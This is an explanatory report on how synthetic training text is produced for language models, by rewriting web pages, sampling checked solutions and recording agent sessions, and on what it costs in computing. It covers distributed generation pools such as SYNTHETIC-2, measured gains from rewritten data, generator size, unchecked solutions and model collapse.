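Rewriting web text often takes only a few percent of the operations needed to train a model on the result. Sampling many solutions to hard problems can take ten times as many operations as training. In tests, models of up to 8 billion parameters needed much less training text to reach a given level of performance when trained on a mix of real and rewritten text. Synthetic data suits scattered machines better than rollouts do, because the generators never need new weights.

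### Three ways to produce text

Developers rewrite web text as follows.

1. They take documents from a collection of web pages, usually after removing duplicates and junk.
2. A generator reads each document along with an instruction, such as to turn it into a list of questions and answers.
3. The generator writes the new version, and a filter removes any that break off or repeat themselves.
4. The developers mix the new text with ordinary web text.

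In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) turned web pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions, tables, tutorials and lists of frequently asked questions. Their collection, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar work in Korean, in which a small model rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers.

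The second method is to have a strong reasoning model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and to save the solutions that pass, or only the best of each group. NVIDIA produces mathematics, programming and science data with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and checks it with compilers and numerical tests.

Developers can also record agent sessions.

1. They set up a task in a sandbox with tools, such as a terminal or a search engine.
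2. A model works on the task while the system logs every command and every result.
3. A grader checks the outcome.
4. The developers save the successful sessions as training text.

Tool-use sessions now go into early training too. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining collection of 8.2 trillion tokens with a substantially larger share of tool-use sessions and code from whole software projects than its predecessor. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) proposes generating such sessions directly from ordinary text, without predefined tools. This would suit machines that cannot run sandboxes, but if a model also writes the tools' replies, they might differ from what real tools would return.

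### Text that does not go stale

In all three methods, the generator's weights can stay fixed for the whole project, so a machine downloads them once and then needs only prompts or source documents. SmolLM2, the 1.7-billion-parameter model used to generate FinePhrase, is 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and takes four and a half minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. It generated about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100. At roughly four bytes per token, sending that text takes 0.3 megabits per second. Fetching source documents of the same length takes another 0.3, so a home connection could handle the traffic for many H100s.

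Delays do not harm synthetic data either. When four distant machines share one large model, passing data between them can add half an hour to the time needed to generate a text of 10,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning with an update every two minutes, that delay would make a rollout about 15 updates staler. But a solution saved as synthetic data is just as useful half an hour later, and the machines can work on other texts while they wait, so only the pool's total output matters.

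The generator can also be a different model from the one the developer is training. This lets a company have strangers run an open model while it keeps its own weights secret, which it cannot do with rollouts. But text from a fixed generator, unlike rollouts, does not reflect the current mistakes of the model being trained.

Mixed hardware is already in use. DatologyAI, which prepares training data for others, first generated text on a cluster of H100s. It found this system rigid and switched to one that can combine several types of chip, according to its *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025).

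### SYNTHETIC-2

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, has generated synthetic data with a public pool. In *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), the company invited anyone with a suitable graphics chip to join. In three days, 1,253 chips around the world produced four million reasoning traces, which are answers with the reasoning behind them, according to the company's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). Of these chips, 736 were H100s or H200s in machines of eight, and the rest included many gaming cards.

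The main generator was DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has hundreds of billions of parameters. When several machines shared it, each held a block of consecutive layers. The software grouped machines that were close together and similar in speed. If one machine in a group failed, the software gave the group's work to other machines.

It is unclear how much of DeepSeek's output came from gaming cards. Prime Intellect's published example configuration for this model uses either one machine with eight H200s or two machines with eight H100s or A100s each. Gaming cards could also run the project's smaller models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

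Prime Intellect extended TOPLOC, its method for checking volunteers' work, to models split across several machines. If the final output passes, every machine in the group gets credit. If it fails, a validator repeats the calculation block by block until it finds the first faulty machine. The new version also checks how each token was chosen, so a volunteer cannot generate text with another model and then run it through the right one. Checking every trace would add about 4 percent to the computing used to generate them. Prime Intellect reports 37 false alarms in four million traces.

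The collection included more than 20 kinds of tasks, such as predicting a program's output and putting scrambled sentences in order. For the verified part, the company kept DeepSeek's answers that earned full marks, or more than 0.7 on tasks with partial marks. Three smaller models also attempted the tasks that a program could check, and their success rates show how hard each task is. A pool can therefore help select tasks for reinforcement learning as well as write training text.

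The four million traces include failed attempts and the smaller models' answers, so fewer than four million are suitable as worked examples. The project shows that scattered machines can produce this kind of data quickly, but neither announcement reports results from a model trained on the traces, so there is no evidence in them of how much the data improves a model.

### Operations for generating and training

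Suppose the generator has Ng active parameters and writes k tokens for every token that developers keep. At two operations per parameter, each kept token takes 2 × k × Ng operations. A model with Nt active parameters then spends 6 × Nt operations learning from it. Therefore:

generating operations ÷ training operations = (k × Ng) ÷ (3 × Nt)

| Generator | Model being trained | Tokens written per token kept | Generating ÷ training |
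|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30 billion | 1 | 3% |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | 1 | 33% |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | 30 | 10 times |
| 300 billion | 30 billion | 3 | 10 times |

The formula leaves out the operations needed to process the source text. A rewriting model uses 2 × Ng operations for each source token, so if the source is as long as the new version, the 3 percent in the first row becomes nearly 7 percent. Chip time rises by a smaller proportion than the operation count, because chips process existing text more efficiently than they generate new text.

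Generating synthetic text takes less computing per model when several models train on the same text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Four of them share one collection of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which are synthetic. If a generator with 30 billion active parameters had written all the synthetic text, it would have performed about 65 percent as many operations as training the 7-billion-parameter model took, or about 10 percent as many as training all four models took.

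As with rollouts, generation takes a larger share of chip time than of operations. Niklaus and colleagues compared the cost of FinePhrase with the costs of three earlier collections, SYNTH, Cosmopedia and REWIRE. For the last column, I assume that a 30-billion-parameter model trains on the same text at 40 percent of its chips' peak speed, or about 8 million tokens per H100-hour.

| Collection | Generator | Tokens | H100-hours | Generating ÷ training time |
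|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | 14,700 | 0.24 |
| SYNTH | Specially trained models | 80 billion | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Over 3 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | 352,000 | 7 |

By the formula, FinePhrase would take 2 percent as many operations as training. Its share of chip time is 13 times as high because SmolLM2 used about 3 percent of each H100's arithmetic capacity. The hours come from the developers' reports, so differences in software and hardware also affect the comparison.

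The largest projects, including K2-Horizon, now use about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. *Eating the Rainbow* reports that DatologyAI combined more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion from the web for Arcee AI's Trinity models. At FinePhrase's rate, 1,000 H100s would generate 10 trillion tokens in 13 days, but at REWIRE's rate they would need more than a year.

### What rewritten text improves

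*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on web text, rewritten web text, machine-written textbooks or mixtures of these. With large amounts of training text, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30 percent.

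The speed-up does not count the computing used to generate the text. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter generator. By the formula, generating a third of the text for a 1-billion-parameter model adds 78 percent to the training operations. This reduces a fivefold speed-up to 2.8-fold, or to about twofold if the generator also processes source documents of the same length. For a 30-billion-parameter model, generating the text would add less than 3 percent. But the team's projections suggest that a high share of synthetic text works less well for larger models.

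The comparison also used unfiltered web pages, so simple filtering might have achieved some of the same gain for less. Niklaus and colleagues used stronger baselines. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged the scores on 12 tests. DCLM, the best web collection they tried, scored 13.77. A high-quality selection from another collection, FineWeb, scored 11.82. They then rewrote text from the FineWeb selection with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model:

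| Rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Scores varied by up to about 0.5 between repeated runs, so the tutorials' lead over DCLM is doubtful, but the mathematics problems' lead is probably real. Tables generated with SmolLM2 scored 17.18.

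Much of the gain came from a few tests. Tables added almost 19 points on SQuAD, a reading test, but lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. Mixing in web text reversed much of that loss. Niklaus and colleagues warn that rewritten text may help partly because it resembles the test questions.

Rewriting could also let developers use many low-quality pages that they now throw away. A model trained only on low-quality FineWeb pages scored 8.83. When the team replaced half of the high-quality training text with such pages rewritten as tutorials, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99.

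Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text, about twice the share that worked best for Kang and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted mostly human-written text, which favours training on such text, while Niklaus and colleagues gave their models questions to answer.

DatologyAI reports gains on a larger model, with 8 billion parameters. With DatologyAI's rewritten data in the mixture, the model needed 23 billion tokens to match the results of training on 180 billion tokens from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. After the full 180 billion tokens, it scored an average of 7.1 points higher than with RedPajama across 14 tests. The lead over NVIDIA's synthetic data, a harder comparison, was 2.6 points. DatologyAI sells this service. It also started from better web pages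 than RedPajama's, so the 7.1-point gain overstates the effect of rewriting.

Rewriting may help most when real text is scarce. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compares rewriting text with repeating it when training a 400-million-parameter model. The average score on nine tests was 46.8 percent with repetition and 50.3 percent with rewriting. When the researchers built the rewriting model from the small model itself, the score was 49.8 percent. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on knowledge from a stronger model, although the researchers used an outside dataset to teach the rewriting model to follow instructions.

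SYNTH's measured benefit depends heavily on the choice of test. The French company Pleias built it from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, generating a hundred questions for each passage, with answers and reasoning. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat models trained on web documents or Wikipedia by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after those models had received extra training in answering questions. Yet in Niklaus and colleagues' tests, SYNTH scored only 10.03, well below DCLM. The Pleias models also did poorly on tests that require broad knowledge from the web, which the Wikipedia articles could not supply.

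### Does a larger generator help?

For rewriting, a generator with a few billion parameters is usually enough. Niklaus and colleagues tested five sizes of Gemma on the mathematics format:

| Generator | Score of a 1.2-billion-parameter model | Score of a 6.2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
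| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

Other teams also found that larger generators stop producing better training text above a certain size, but they put that size higher. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter one was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. DatologyAI found little improvement beyond 3 billion parameters. The useful size also depends on the instruction. Niklaus and colleagues got better results from 4 billion parameters than from 1 billion when they used REWIRE's more complicated instruction, which has the generator plan before it writes.

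*Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* also reports that the choice of model family can matter more than size. SmolLM2 produced better training text than a Qwen model of the same size, although only 68 percent of its mathematics texts in a sample of 1,000 contained a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen's. SmolLM2's text was probably better because it was more varied. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen texts began in exactly the same way.

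A small rewriter fits on a single gaming card, so almost any machine could join the pool. But a small rewriter also needs less computing, and a developer with a large cluster may not need outside help for a job that takes 1,000 chips 13 days.

Solving problems is different from rewriting text, because the generator has to work out the answer instead of being given the facts. For hard problems, a larger generator needs less computing because it succeeds more often. Suppose developers want correct solutions to train a 30-billion-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter generator that succeeds once in a thousand attempts takes 11 times as many operations as the training. A 30-billion-parameter generator that succeeds half the time takes two thirds as many operations as the training.

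### Are unchecked solutions good enough?

Developers can avoid most of this computing by keeping wrong solutions. K2-Horizon's pretraining text includes reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks, and its developers left most of it unchecked. They argue that a model learns from every token separately. If a solution contains the line "2 + 2 = 5", one token is wrong, but thousands of others may still show valid steps and correct notation. Discarding the whole solution would lose those useful tokens and make the collection less varied. The developers removed texts that broke off or repeated themselves, because these faults spoil many tokens.

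Keeping every generated solution, including those with mistakes, is reasonable for pretraining because the model also sees trillions of other tokens. It is riskier when an early mistake shapes everything after it, or in a small set of examples that teaches a model how to answer. Keeping every solution also reduces the pool's work, to one thirtieth if developers would otherwise have kept one solution in thirty.

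Training on unchecked text does not seem to prevent strong results. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.6 percent on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, before any reinforcement learning, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 87.9 percent after all its training. But the two models differ in many other ways, and K2-Horizon had also trained on almost 2 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text.

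*K2-Horizon* also suggests that small experiments can be a poor guide to the best data mixture for a large model. Its developers compared three mixtures of web and synthetic text, and the one that worked best for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was predicted to be the worst at 32 billion parameters, by about two points. Mathematics and question-and-answer text helped small models quickly but then stopped helping, while larger models gained more from web text. The developers attribute their largest gains to new and varied text, and say the mixture mattered much less.

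To get variety, they combined topics with independent choices such as style or difficulty, which gave 66 billion possible prompts for programming tasks alone. They also based texts on documents from an index of 994 million web pages. To check for variety, they compressed the results, because repetitive text compresses more than varied text. The final versions compressed about as much as natural text. A pool could give each machine different documents and combinations, so that thousands of copies of one model don't keep writing the same thing.

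### Model collapse

Models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the best-known experiments, published in 2024. Researchers trained a model on real data, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The later models gradually lost information about the real data.

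When models are trained on text from earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 texts. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the bird. If none does, the next model trained on those texts never learns about it, and neither does any model after that.

Model collapse depends on replacing the real data in every generation. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, showed in a simplified mathematical model that collapse is unavoidable when each generation trains only on synthetic data. They also found that models can avoid collapse when real data is mixed in, as long as the amount of synthetic data stays below a maximum. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), researchers kept the original data and added each generation's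 output to it, and collapse no longer occurred. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding new real data in each generation.

Synthetic data may not help even when a model avoids collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* points out that a model trained on too much accumulated synthetic text can do worse than one trained only on real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also stresses keeping a high enough share of real data.

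Rewriting is safer than writing from scratch, because every text starts from a real document. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten text, even when it made up the whole training set. Training on textbooks that a model wrote from outlines did show losses like those the theory predicts. They trained only one generation of models, so they did not test what happens when each model rewrites text for the next.

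Checking the output is another defence, because the checker adds information that the generator lacks, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. But a checker can only remove wrong answers. It cannot restore a rare method that the generator has stopped producing, so verified data still needs variety.

### One learner still has to read the text

The model has to learn from the text in successive updates, no matter how many machines write it. Better data therefore improves a training run without letting the learner use more chips, and may even reduce the number it can use. DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model reached the same score with 7.8 times less text. If the critical batch size grows with the amount of text to the power of 0.47, as the law from 2024 suggests, the shorter run has a critical batch 2.6 times smaller. It needs about a third as many updates, but each can make good use of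 only about two fifths as many chips.

A developer could instead use synthetic data to make a run longer than the supply of real text allows. By the same law, doubling the text from 10 trillion to 20 trillion tokens raises the critical batch by 39 percent, so the learner can use 39 percent more chips efficiently, but the run needs 44 percent more updates, one after another. A pool that generates ten times as much text as the developer keeps can be far larger than the learner, but the extra computing improves the selection of text and does not shorten the run.
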